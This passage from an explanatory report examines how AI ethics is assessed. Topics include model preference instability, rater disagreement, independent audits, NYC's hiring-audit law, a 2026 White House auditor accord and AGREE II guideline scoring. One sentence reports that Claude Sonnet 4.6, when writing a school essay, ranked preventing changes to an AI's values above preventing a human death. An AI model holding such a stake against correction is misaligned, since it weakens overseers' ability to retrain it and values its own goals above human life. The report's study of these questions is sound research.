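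The 55% in the last row calls for caution. The models received no instructions and wrote free-form advice, which another AI model sorted into the verdict categories. Two people who checked a sample agreed only moderately on how to sort it (kappa 0.57), and about a fifth of the advice contained no verdict.

The task in which a question appears can also affect a model's answer. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, June 2026) reports on more than 1.2 million choices by five models. The models chose between two options either with no stated purpose or while preparing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In one part of the study, the models compared countries, for example on which has the more interesting culture. For Llama 3.3 70B, changing the task made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, compared with 10% for paraphrasing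 and 5% for changing the temperature (randomness) setting.

In another part, the team estimated how much each model valued 50 outcomes, such as averting a death or receiving money, and calculated exchange rates between them in each of the five settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest rate across settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When the task was a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI's values above preventing one death for six of seven world regions, and for none of them when there was no stated task.

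Part of the 2.47 is probably noise. The highest of five estimates always exceeds the lowest, and a ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. The rate between human lives and large sums of money is less affected by this instability, but it still varied by a factor of about 1.9. A model that drafts a school essay may also be choosing what a pupil would write, and Trhlik and colleagues did not try to separate this from a change in the model's own preferences. The cause may not matter much to an employer or a school, since the output differs either way.

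### The evidence for stable preferences

Other results point towards stability. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models' preferences formed coherent rankings and survived translation into seven languages, new labels and rephrasing. When Trhlik and colleagues tested this claim, much of it also held across tasks. The models' rankings of all 50 outcomes in different settings had an average correlation of 0.96. The instability was mostly in finer comparisons, such as between lives in different regions.

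In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten models a standard 40-item questionnaire about values and 3,000 everyday situations from Reddit, in which the models chose between actions that expressed different values. In the situations, the models' value profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00. For the four models tested at several temperatures, the profiles hardly changed.

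They also worded every prompt in five ways. Questionnaire scores varied by 9.3% across the wordings (the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean). Choices of action varied by 2.5%, and scores on two tasks where a model had to pick the action that fitted a named value varied by 1.7% and 1.8%. This is a reason to test models on their decisions rather than on their self-descriptions, particularly as the two kinds of result correlated at only about 0.3.

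The gap between 9.3% and 2.5% may be partly due to the size of the tests. The situations yielded 15,000 questions, so changes in individual answers could cancel out, while the questionnaire had only 40 items. The rewordings also did not change the format, and format caused many of the problems with the Reddit verdicts.

A model can therefore have a stable profile and still give unstable answers. Jotautaitė, Phuong and colleagues (2025), in *From Stability to Inconsistency*, found both in the same models. When choosing among six actions, nearly all the models favoured care and fairness over loyalty and sanctity. But GPT-4o rarely chose the action that reflected sanctity from a list, yet agreed with it comparatively often when it was presented alone.

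It is unclear whether larger models are more consistent. *Can We Trust Them?* (Delaflor, Delgado Solorzano and Toxtli, 2025) tested 24 models on 70 ethical scenarios and found that larger ones were generally more consistent. In the deployment study, the smallest model changed least from task to task and Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed most. Both findings may be right, because the two studies varied different things.

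People are not perfectly consistent either. When Huang and colleagues showed 47 participants a few of the situations twice in one session, with the four options reordered, the participants repeated their choice only 69.4% of the time. Critics of language models seldom mention such a baseline. Human inconsistency does not excuse an inconsistent hiring product, though, because an employer may run thousands of applications through one prompt and apply the same quirk to all of them.

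How much instability matters depends on how the result is used. A regulator who wants to know how often the CV product treats men and women alike can accept some changes in individual decisions if the overall rate holds steady. But those changes matter to a rejected applicant, who might have got an interview with a different layout of the same prompt.

### Better rubrics or published disagreement

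When assessors disagree, the usual remedy is to write clearer rules and train people to apply them. This works if they disagree because a word is vague or because they treat the evidence differently. In the security study, the assessors could settle most disputes with a rule that a safeguard counts as present only if there is firm evidence for it.

Specific questions seem to help assessors agree in ethics too. For *PrinciplismQA* (2025), three clinical experts graded 480 answers about medical ethics against lists of points that a good answer should contain. Their ICC was 0.67, more than twice the psychiatrists' best result. The tasks were different, so the comparison is rough, but it is easier to agree on whether an answer mentions consent than on whether it is empathetic. Broader categories also raise agreement, though they capture less detail. The two people who sorted the models' free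 advice had a kappa of 0.57 with five verdicts and 0.76 when they only had to decide whether the narrator was to blame.

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training would have helped their psychiatrists, who they argue had understood the rubric. They also argue that there may be no correct answer for discussion to uncover. As one of the psychiatrists put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." Jafari and colleagues add that longer discussion might produce conformity instead of independent judgement.

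They are probably right about the values but too pessimistic about the rubric. The form could have included two factual questions, whether the answer states that it comes from an AI and whether it suggests professional help. A and C would probably have ticked the same boxes. They would still have disagreed about whether the reminder is necessary, but the disagreement would have been visible instead of hidden in a score for "boundaries". Conformity is also sometimes the aim. Driving examiners and inspectors who enforce legal requirements are supposed to apply the same rules whatever they think of them.

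The sharpest dispute is over averaging ratings. Supporters argue that individual errors partly cancel out, and the psychiatrists' pooled ICC rose from 0.269 for one rater to 0.525 for the average of three. By the same formula, the average of nine similar psychiatrists would reach about 0.77, which counts as excellent. But averaging would not reduce the disagreement among the nine. Their average would be a repeatable measure of such a panel's overall view, and where A gives a 4 and C gives a 2, it would be near 3, a score neither would defend.

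Jafari and colleagues therefore call averaging a policy choice. Strict disclaimers may put off people who have no other help, while lax ones may lead users to mistake a chatbot for a therapist. Averaging settles that trade-off without anyone having argued for the result. The same objection applies to taking a majority vote or following the strictest expert. A chatbot must either include the reminder or leave it out, so somebody has to choose a rule, and it is reasonable to ask them to publish that rule along with the ratings that went into it.

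To find out which remedy they need, assessors can exchange reasons, rate the disputed items again separately, and re-rate some old items without seeing their first scores. If someone changes a rating because they had missed a document or misread a term, the rubric needs work. If assessors contradict their own earlier scores, they need more training or a simpler scale. If they are consistent, understand each other and still differ, the report should give each view and the reasons for it. Jafari and colleagues suggest asking experts to state their approach before they start, and having a person review the most disputed cases when the system is in use.

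A team can't measure how far its assessors agree if it keeps only their average scores. In *A Capability Framework for Evaluating Agentic AI Platforms in Regulated Enterprises* (2026), a panel scored competing products from 1 to 10, but nobody kept the individual scores, so the paper could not report how far the panel had agreed.

The two teams that disagreed about career breaks in the CV product had the same data but different values. A better rubric could only favour one team's values, and averaging their ratings would make the product "partly fair". A more useful report would state that the product is fair if a career break is a legitimate reason to reject someone and unfair if it is not.

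## Who carries out the assessment and what they are allowed to see

Two assessors with the same values and rubric may still write different reports if one works for the vendor. An assessment is first-party when the system's developer carries it out, and third-party when someone independent of the developer does. But "independent" can mean several things, and a vendor that hires a consultant may mean only some of them.

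An assessment's independence depends on who pays for it, chooses its scope, controls its publication and decides what the assessors may see. Assessors who hope for another contract have a reason to please the client. Whoever chooses the scope can keep a weakness out of the report, for instance by limiting a fairness test to gender when the product does worse on ethnicity. Whoever controls publication can leave out most of what a good assessment found, as the CV product's vendor did when it reduced the university team's findings to one line on its website. Assessors may also need permission to see the code, internal test results or complaints, and whoever grants it can limit what they check.

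Four ways of assessing the CV product show how these parts combine:

| Assessors | Who pays | Who chooses the scope | Who controls publication | What the assessors can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor's own staff | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor | Everything the vendor has |
| A consultant the vendor hires | The vendor | Usually the vendor | The vendor, unless the contract gives the consultant that right | Whatever the vendor agrees to show |
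| Researchers working without the vendor's help | A university or a grant | The researchers | The researchers | What any customer sees |
| A regulator's inspectors | The public | The regulator, within the law | The regulator | Whatever the law lets them demand |

In the first three rows, more independent assessors have less access. A regulator can have both independence and access, but only if it has legal powers and enough skilled staff to use them.

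The vendor's update marks applicants down for career breaks, and how much assessors can learn about this fault depends on their access. Researchers with "black-box" access can only submit applications to the product and read its answers. They could find the fault by sending pairs of applications that differ only in a career break, but they would have to suspect it first, and the vendor could close their account. Assessors with "white-box" access can also examine the system's internals, which might lead them to the cause. With employers' hiring records, they could count the women who lost an interview. To learn whether the vendor had known about the fault, they would need its test logs and internal messages. The vendor's staff can see all of this, but they have the most to lose from publishing it.

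### What developers and outsiders report

In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) measured how much developers and third parties each publish. The study, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, covers general-purpose models, not the products companies build on them. They collected 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources such as papers and leaderboards. Third parties alone produced 211 of the later sources, and developers alone produced 17. In the other 20, developers tested rivals' models as well as their own.

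The team looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance across groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of the people who label data and moderate content. A source got 0 for a subject it did not cover, 1 for a vague mention, 2 for a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 for enough detail to understand the result in context.

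Developers' reports averaged 0.77, while third-party evaluations averaged 2.64. The same gap appeared in all seven subjects in a regression. Only 15 of the 186 release reports (8.06%) mentioned the labour behind data and moderation, and third-party evaluations hardly covered it either.

The two averages are less comparable than they look. A developer's release report gets a zero for every subject it leaves out, so one that covered only bias, but covered it in full, would average 3 ÷ 7, or 0.43. An equally detailed third-party paper on bias seems to have counted as a 3, because an average of 2.64 would be almost impossible if single-topic papers got six zeros each. The third-party papers are also a selected group, because Reuel and colleagues kept only those that had passed peer review. Evaluations that researchers started but never published do not appear.

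The developers' average of 0.77 may be too high for release reports alone. The study's quarterly figures for the 186 release reports give an average of about 0.56, so the higher figure probably includes what developers published later.

The scores also measure only how much detail evaluators report, so the study supports the claim that outsiders who publish explain their work far more fully than developers do, but not that their tests are better. It also leaves out evaluations that developers invited outside bodies, such as the UK's AI Security Institute, to carry out, because most of them cover other subjects, such as biological weapons. Those evaluations would have been the most useful for separating the effect of independence from the effect of access.

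Comparing developers avoids some of these problems, since all their release reports were assessed on the same seven subjects. In a sample of developers, Google averaged 1.30, Meta 1.18, OpenAI 0.74, Anthropic 0.51 and Mistral 0.32. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after the third quarter of 2023. Developers had evidently been able to report these costs before then, so a lack of methods does not explain the fall. Reporting on bias also declined overall, although it recovered from 0.32 in the second-to-last quarter studied to 1.09 in the last.

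Ten interviews with people who work for model developers suggest some reasons. One interviewee from a for-profit company said that bias was not a priority in the current political climate and called it "something we downplay". Another said that companies leave out environmental figures because they do not want to look bad. Companies often run such evaluations only if these "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content got the most attention, and interviewees said this was partly because an offensive answer can damage a company's reputation.

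Reluctance explains only some of the gaps. Interviewees also complained of too few staff and missing methods, particularly for privacy and labour. There were only ten interviewees, nearly all from Europe and North America, so their accounts cannot show how common each motive is, but they fit the pattern in the scores.

Reuel and colleagues disclose a conflict of interest. Some members of the research coalition behind the study, including some of its authors, had contributed to the models or evaluations it scored. The team says it applied the same procedure to all the models and evaluations.

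### The case for self-assessment

Developers know things that outsiders cannot find out. Outsiders can test a model for bias through its public interface, but they cannot learn from its answers how much the training data's labellers earned. To estimate the energy a model uses, they need to know how much computing it took and where, and one interviewee reported that some compute providers will not disclose even a data centre's zip code.

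Developers can also assess a system before anyone uses it. The CV product's vendor could run a fairness test on every update, overnight and at little cost, and withdraw any update that penalises career breaks. A yearly outside audit might not find the fault until eleven months later. An outside auditor will also have fewer records to check if the vendor never runs its own tests.

Cost is also a concern, especially for small companies. Avani Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues for stricter rules on outside auditors but accepts that audits would leave gaps in the market if smaller developers could not afford them. She heads Schellman, which sells such audits, so she is conceding a point against her own interest.

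The main argument against self-assessment is that developers can leave out unfavorable results. A vendor can try ten prompts and publish the best result, or drop a test that went badly. An honest vendor and a dishonest one may publish identical reports, so a buyer has little reason to trust the honest one more.

Hiring an outsider weakens this incentive but does not remove it, because companies that choose their own auditors may prefer lenient ones. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary from inside the audit business, argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument is plausible, though the auditors who make it would also gain from less competition.

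The credibility of a self-assessment depends on the claim. An unfavourable result is fairly credible because the vendor has no reason to invent it, so the AI Ethics Impact Group's early idea of letting manufacturers declare their own low grades makes sense. A favourable claim is riskier to fake if outsiders can easily test it. For example, a journalist could quickly disprove a vendor's false claim that changing a name never changes the decision. Outside checks are most needed for claims that flatter the vendor and that nobody can test without its records, such as the claim that a person reviews every rejected application.

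The developer can therefore do the measuring and documenting, while an outsider with access to the records checks a sample. Any confidentiality agreement should leave the outsider free to publish the findings, as in Hauschke and Hildebrandt's specification.

### What assessors should disclose about themselves

A buyer who reads that an "independent expert" assessed the CV product needs to know how the vendor found the expert and what terms they agreed on. Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Audit Cards*, propose that every evaluation report include these facts, on a separate card or in the report. They derived six features from 25 earlier works and refined them in interviews with experts. They also want assessors to justify their choices and state their assumptions and the limits of their findings.

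They then checked 20 reports on advanced AI models, published between 2023 and early 2025 by developers and outside organisations:

| Feature | What the assessors disclose | How many of the 20 reports did so |
|---|---|---|
| Who | Their expertise, and their background, including earlier evaluations and their own standpoint | 12 gave expertise, 3 background |
| What | The part of the system they evaluated, the purpose, and the changes that would make the result out of date | All gave some account of the scope; none said when the result would expire |
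| How | The procedure, and how to interpret the scores | All, in varying detail |
| Access and resources | Whether they saw the internals, whether safeguards were on, and their time, computing power and money | 7 |
| Integrity | How the developer or client chose them, who paid, and any conflicts of interest | 3 |
| Review and communication | Any independent check of the work, and a way for readers to send corrections | 4 covered quality review, 5 gave a route for corrections |

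Reports most often leave out the facts that bear most directly on independence. The three reports that included something on integrity all came from developers, and they mostly described contracts with people in the human comparison group, not the terms for the assessors. The check included seven reports by outside bodies (the research organisations Apollo Research and METR, and the UK's AI Security Institute), and none got any credit for integrity. These bodies may well have been independent, but a reader could not have confirmed it from their reports.

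Staufer and colleagues suggest why. Assessors work under time pressure, and some think the technical details are enough to show the quality of their work. People now judge evaluators informally, by reputation, which may work while there are only a few well-known evaluators but will work less well as more firms enter the market. Some of the experts also pointed out that developers choose whether to give outsiders access to proprietary models, so an evaluator who describes the terms of access in an unflattering way may worry about not being invited back.

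Official guidance does little to correct this. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies the team examined, 8 covered disclosure about the integrity of the process, and only 2 covered disclosure of the assessors' access and resources.

The assessors of the CV product could easily add an expiry condition, stating that their result lapses when the vendor retrains the model or changes the prompt, much as results lapse under the MISSION KI standard. Regular retesting can also deal with ageing results. Avani Desai describes a new offering from the accountants' body AICPA and the company AIUC that includes quarterly retests of AI agents.

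The check covers only a small sample of reports, mostly on what models can do and how dangerous they are, and its three-point scale hides many differences. It also measures only disclosure, so a report could get full marks for review by stating that nobody had reviewed the work and explaining why.

Assessors may object that the card adds work, which would burden small organisations most. They may also want to protect their staff's privacy, so Staufer and colleagues suggest describing the team as a whole. Readers also cannot easily verify the disclosures, which is a harder problem.

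### New York City's law on hiring software

New York City has taken some of these decisions away from employers and vendors. Its Local Law 144, passed in 2021, was the first law to require bias audits of commercial software and publication of the results, according to *Null Compliance* (2024). Employers that use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion must have them independently audited every year, publish a summary and notify candidates, as the law firm Lowenstein Sandler (2023) explains. The city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023.

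The city's regulations require the auditor to calculate impact ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the rate for the group selected most often. In the earlier example, the CV product selected 38% of men and 30% of women, so the ratio for women is 30 ÷ 38, or 0.79. That is just below 0.8, a level US authorities have long used as a warning sign in employment cases. The New York law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.79, or even 0.5, and still comply with it, although anti-discrimination law continues to apply.

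The regulations bar auditors who helped develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or the vendor. They also set a minimum scope for the audit and require a summary to be published. But the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor, and an auditor can meet the requirements without looking at age, disability or career breaks. *Null Compliance* avoids the law's term, "bias audit", because the audits measure only one kind of bias and cover few groups.

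Few employers have published audit reports or the required notices. Soon after enforcement began, Fleischer-Black found public results from five companies (*NYC AI Audit Law*). For *Null Compliance*, 155 students then searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 (4.6%) and notices from 13 (3.3%).

The other 373 did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such tools, and others may have decided that their tools fall outside the legal definition, a decision the law leaves largely to them. Outsiders cannot distinguish an employer that has nothing to audit from one that is hiding a bad result, and the study's title refers to this. This discretion probably also makes the published ratios look better than the true picture, because an employer with a poor result has a reason to stop using the tool or to decide that the law does not apply.

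Enforcement has not filled the gap. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law. The department had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies and made 13 recommendations, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). These cases were not proven, and one company could account for several. Even so, greater strictness alone cannot explain a difference this large.

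DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the department's reviews. Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* notes that the department has promised to adopt most of the recommendations. DLA Piper, Timko and Schmidt all expect stricter enforcement, though law firms and audit firms benefit when employers expect it.

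The Comptroller's findings suggest that the law's main fault is its enforcement, which the city could improve without changing the law. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026, instead faults the law's scope, which it considers too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. The scope problem seems harder to solve. A more active department could make covered employers publish, but its inspectors would first need access to hiring systems to find out which employers are covered.

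The same article warns that badly designed outside assessment may protect AI companies more than the people their systems affect. For example, an employer could use a published ratio of 0.95 for the CV product to answer an applicant who had complained about age discrimination.

### Outside auditors for six US companies

The largest current experiment with outside auditors is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which the heads of leading AI companies signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the US administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on the most advanced models, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives reports from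 both the team and the auditor. The accord is voluntary and creates no new legal duties.

On 3 December, the administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) set deadlines. Each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. The companies will also aim to have the board committee meet by 31 January to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

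The accord calls for independence without defining it. Avani Desai objects that it does not settle who is qualified to audit, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. Her firm could win business from stricter rules, but the accord does leave this gap. A company could, for example, hire as its auditor the firm that helped design its controls.

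The accord handles reporting lines better than other aspects of auditor independence. Auditors whose findings go to a board committee do not have to rely on the managers they have criticised to pass them on. The accord leaves the other aspects to the companies, which choose and pay the auditor. None of the dated commitments requires them to publish the findings or give the auditor a minimum level of access.

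How much access an auditor needs also depends on the task, which public sources describe differently. The White House statement in December referred to an auditor "to monitor model safety", which would require repeated tests of the models. Checking that controls exist could require little more than documents and interviews. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that the auditors are to assess whether systems work as their designers intended. That is a weak standard for an ethics assessment, because the CV product would meet it if its designers had intended to penalise career breaks.

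Some of the companies already give outside evaluators access on the companies' own terms. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asks whether Anthropic's approach will lead to meaningful oversight. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so they may yet define independence, but they would then be writing the rules for their own auditors. A government or an outside body could write those rules instead, and could also accredit the auditors.

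The accord's controls cover dangers such as cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. The reported subjects do not include fairness or privacy, so a company could meet every deadline without any outsider checking how its models treat job applicants.

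## How the quality of an ethics guideline is scored

An independent auditor who sees every record can still reach a bad verdict by applying bad criteria. Assessors often take their criteria from an ethics guideline. If a guideline on hiring software covers sex and ethnicity but not career breaks, an auditor who follows it may pass the CV product even though its latest version marks applicants down for such breaks. Nothing in the audit report would look wrong. Buyers therefore have reason to ask how the guideline's developers chose their principles, whom they consulted and who paid them.

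Early researchers mostly looked at which principles the guidelines mention. The best-known count, from 2019, covered 84 documents. No principle appeared in all of them, but five, including transparency and privacy, appeared in more than half. A later count covered 200 documents. These counts show how far organisations agree on the words, but they are little help in choosing a guideline, because anyone can easily copy a popular list of principles.

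*Artificial intelligence ethics has a black box problem* (2023) used published information to examine how the developers of 47 major documents had worked. This information did not always make clear who the developers were or how they had arrived at their guidance. Developers who had involved outside groups produced more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply. Consultation may not have caused the improvement, since an organisation with enough time and money to consult people can also put more of both into writing its guideline. Companies were the least likely to involve outside groups, and few developers of any kind had engaged with the general public.

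### How AGREE II works

Medicine has a longer history of judging guidelines, because a doctor who follows a bad one may harm patients. The most widely used instrument is AGREE II, made for clinical guidelines. Appraisers read the guideline and rate 23 statements about it from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The statements fall into six domains:

| Domain | Items | What the appraisers look for |
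|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 3 | The aims, the questions covered and the people to whom the guideline applies |
| Stakeholder involvement | 3 | Whether the relevant professions took part, whether the developers sought the views of the people affected, and who should use the guideline |
| Rigour of development | 8 | How the developers found and judged evidence, reached their recommendations, obtained outside review and planned updates |
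| Clarity of presentation | 3 | Whether the recommendations are specific and easy to find, and the options clear |
| Applicability | 4 | Likely obstacles, practical advice, costs and ways to monitor whether people follow the guideline |
| Editorial independence | 2 | Whether the funder influenced the content, and what competing interests the developers had |

For each domain, the appraisers add up their ratings and convert the total into a percentage. *Are Canadian Clinical Practice Guidelines Accounting for Adults With Multiple Chronic Diseases?* gives the formula:

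domain score = (obtained total − minimum possible total) ÷ (maximum possible total − minimum possible total).

Suppose two appraisers rate the rigour of an invented ethics guideline for hiring software:

| Item | Appraiser A | Appraiser B |
|---|---|---|
| Systematic search for evidence | 2 | 3 |
| Clear criteria for selecting evidence | 2 | 2 |
| Strengths and limits of the evidence | 3 | 3 |
| Clear method for reaching recommendations | 6 | 5 |
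| Benefits and risks considered | 5 | 6 |
| Explicit link between recommendations and evidence | 4 | 4 |
| Review by outside experts before publication | 7 | 6 |
| Procedure for updating | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 32 |

With eight items and two appraisers, the lowest possible total is 8 × 2 × 1 = 16 and the highest is 8 × 2 × 7 = 112. The two appraisers gave 64 points in total, so the score is (64 − 16) ÷ (112 − 16) = 48 ÷ 96, or 50%. Subtracting the minimum ensures that a guideline with the worst rating on every item scores 0%. Dividing the total by 112 instead would give that guideline 14% and this one 57%.

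The 50% score doesn't show that these developers obtained good outside review but hardly looked for evidence. The total would also be 64 (56 + 8), and the score 50%, if one appraiser had rated every item 7 and the other had rated every item 1. A report should therefore include the item ratings or at least a measure of agreement between the appraisers.

Domains with few items are also more sensitive to one appraiser's ratings. If one appraiser raises one rating by a point, the score for rigour goes up by one percentage point, but the score for editorial independence, which has only two items, goes up by four.

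### RIGHT, a check on reporting

The RIGHT checklist, published in 2017, is the equivalent for guidelines of the reporting checklists described earlier for studies and tests. It covers only what a guideline reports. It has 22 items, divided into 35 sub-items, and the score is the share of sub-items that the guideline satisfies.

Under one RIGHT item, developers report whether they based the guideline on a new systematic review of the evidence. Developers who state that they did not can get credit for that item, but they would get a low rating for their search under AGREE II.

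In practice the two instruments overlap, because AGREE II appraisers usually have only the published document to assess. Developers who searched carefully but never described the search will get a low score for rigour. In *Artificial Intelligence Reporting Guidelines in Radiology*, Ochman, Korbaś and colleagues (2026) interpret the low rigour scores they found as a sign that developers had described their methods poorly, not necessarily that the advice was poor.

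### What reviewers found

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) were the first to apply both instruments to AI guidance, in their review *Guidelines, Consensus Statements, and Standards for the Use of Artificial Intelligence*. They searched for Chinese and English documents on AI in medicine and kept 36: 19 guidelines, 14 consensus statements and 3 standards, all published between 2019 and 2022. Four people appraised each document. Overall ratings averaged 4.0 out of 7 and ranged from 2.2 to 5.5, and the appraisers would have accepted only five documents without changes.

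Five of the 36 concerned ethics and governance. One was the World Health Organization's guidance on AI in health, and another was a framework of technical standards in which ethics was only one part. The table sets the average scores of these five beside the full sample and the 16 radiology documents that Ochman and colleagues appraised:

| AGREE II domain | All 36 medical documents (average) | The five on ethics (average) | 16 radiology documents (median) |
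|---|---|---|---|
| Scope and purpose | 81.2% | 88.3% | 72.2% |
| Stakeholder involvement | 51.6% | 52.5% | 58.3% |
| Rigour of development | 39.8% | 40.9% | 35.4% |
| Clarity of presentation | 73.0% | 93.6% | 86.1% |
| Applicability | 57.6% | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| Editorial independence | 70.9% | 51.7% | 75.0% |

Rigour is the weakest domain in all three columns. The five ethics documents were exceptionally clear, but only the World Health Organization's took patients' values and preferences into account. None discussed the strengths and limits of its evidence, and only two reported a review by outside experts.

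The 36 documents reported an average of 49.4% of the RIGHT items, ranging from 25.7% to 77.1%. They did best on basic information (79.2%) and worst on review and quality assurance (13.9%). The ethics documents reported slightly more than average overall (54.9%), but only 20% of the items on funding and conflicts of interest, the lowest figure for any subject in the review. There were only five ethics documents, so one unusually good or bad document can shift their average considerably.

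*Guidelines and standard frameworks for artificial intelligence in medicine*, a second review, by Shiferaw, Roloff and colleagues (*JAMIA Open*, January 2025), appraised 11 reporting guidelines, such as CONSORT-AI and DECIDE-AI, but no ethics guidelines. The guidelines scored highest on scope and purpose (68.1% to 93.3%) and editorial independence (75.0% to 97.9%), and lowest on applicability, with a low of 26.0%. Rigour varied widely, and only about half of the developers had followed a standard procedure for writing such guidelines. Six of the 11 scored above 70% for rigour, led by TRIPOD+AI (79.5%) and DECIDE-AI (79.2%), which also had the highest scores for involving stakeholders. The reviewers want future reporting guidelines to cover moral and environmental questions too.

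Newer reviews have hardly added to the evidence on ethics. Vinay, Jodalli and colleagues (2026) scored 27 documents in *Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines*. Only one, an article by Kameyama, Kodera and Inoue on policies for medical AI research, was about ethical, legal and social issues. It got 25% for rigour, the second-lowest score in the review, partly because it did not describe a systematic search for evidence. One of the 16 radiology documents, a set of position statements, was meant to support the ethical adoption of AI.

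No published study appears to have used AGREE II to score general AI ethics guidelines, such as those from governments and technology companies. The scores above are therefore weak evidence about the quality of the documents that most AI ethics assessments draw on. Medical organisations have written guidelines for decades and know what appraisers look for, so general guidelines might well score lower.

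### How far to trust the scores

The formula cannot give more than 100%, but Wang and colleagues report scores as high as 116.7% for clarity. Clarity has three items, so four appraisers can award between 12 and 84 points. A document with full marks should score (84 − 12) ÷ 72, or 100%. Without subtracting the 12, the result is 84 ÷ 72, or 116.7%, so somebody probably left out that step.

The mistake cannot have affected every document, because the lowest clarity score is 6.9%, and without the subtraction no score could be below 16.7%. Where the mistake did occur, it would have added 16.7 percentage points, so some of the averages in the table are probably too high. The team's *Correction* (2023) changed only the funding statement.

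Wang and colleagues state that they derived the overall ratings from the average of the six domains, but their results are inconsistent with that method. The ethics documents averaged 66% across the domains, against 62% for the full sample, yet their overall rating was lower, at 3.7 against 4.0. The appraisers may have given a separate overall rating, which AGREE II also requires. Shiferaw and colleagues note that AGREE II users should not average the domains.

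Vinay and colleagues apparently counted one applicability item under editorial independence. Their totals fit three items in each domain, but applicability should have four and editorial independence two. The misplaced item is probably the one about monitoring, which comes last under applicability. Two guidelines, TRIPOD-LLM and STARD-AI, got 15 points out of 21 for editorial independence, and Vinay and colleagues took this as a sign of influence from funders or competing interests. But full marks for both independence items and the lowest mark for monitoring would also give 7 + 7 + 1 = 15. The developers may have been independent but not explained how to monitor the use of their guidelines.

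Even without such mistakes, two teams can score the same document very differently:

| Rigour of development | Shiferaw and colleagues | Vinay and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI | 75.5% | 97.4% |
| SPIRIT-AI | 76% | 97.9% |
| DECIDE-AI | 79.2% | 100% |

Part of the gap arises because Shiferaw and colleagues considered the item on health benefits and risks too clinical for reporting guidelines and gave every document a median value for it. If that was the middle of the scale, it lowered a perfect document's score by about six points, which cannot explain the whole gap of more than 20. Both teams used four appraisers and reported good agreement among them. High agreement within a team therefore does not mean that another team would give the same score, so scores from different reviews are not comparable.

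Agreement also varies by domain. The two appraisers in the radiology review agreed fairly well on rigour (intraclass correlation 0.78) but poorly on clarity (0.31) and editorial independence (0.36). The result for clarity is less worrying because the 16 documents had similar scores, between 77.8% and 88.9%. Scores for editorial independence ranged from 33.3% to 91.7%, so the appraisers must have read some of the disclosures quite differently.

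More detailed instructions can help appraisers agree. In 2026, Mao, Wang and colleagues appraised 227 rehabilitation guidelines in *Improvement of Clinical Practice Guideline Appraisal by Human Experts and AI Agents*. Even after training, agreement among their four appraisers ranged from −0.09 to 0.66 depending on the domain. The team then wrote a workbook describing high, low and very low performance on each item, with examples. When the appraisers rated the guidelines again with the workbook, agreement rose to between 0.84 and 0.92. Practice and discussion may account for some of the improvement.

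Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a good score, because AGREE II has no official pass mark. Shiferaw and colleagues treated more than 70% for rigour as a sign of high quality. Mao and colleagues required at least 60% in every domain except applicability. In the Canadian review, the minimum was 50% in all six domains. The invented hiring guideline, with 50% for rigour, could meet only the Canadian review's standard.

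### Language models as appraisers

Scoring a guideline with AGREE II takes two to four trained people about an hour and a half each. Two appraisers would need about 250 hours between them to score the 84 documents in the 2019 count. Researchers have therefore tried using language models to do the scoring.

In *Evaluating the Quality of Guidelines Using the AGREE II Tool*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o score 28 guidelines on measuring drug levels in patients. The model scored each guideline four times, and the team compared the results with human appraisers' previously published scores. The model took about three minutes per guideline. Its intraclass correlation with the human scores was 0.753, which the team called substantial.

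That figure makes the model look more dependable than it was on individual scores. On average, it scored domains 12.5 percentage points higher than people did, and most of its scores fell between 30.6 points below the human score and 55.5 points above it. If people gave a guideline 40% in some domain, the model might therefore give it anything from about 10% to 95%. The team accepted any score within 33.3 points of the human one, a very generous margin, and 18.5% of the scores still fell outside it.

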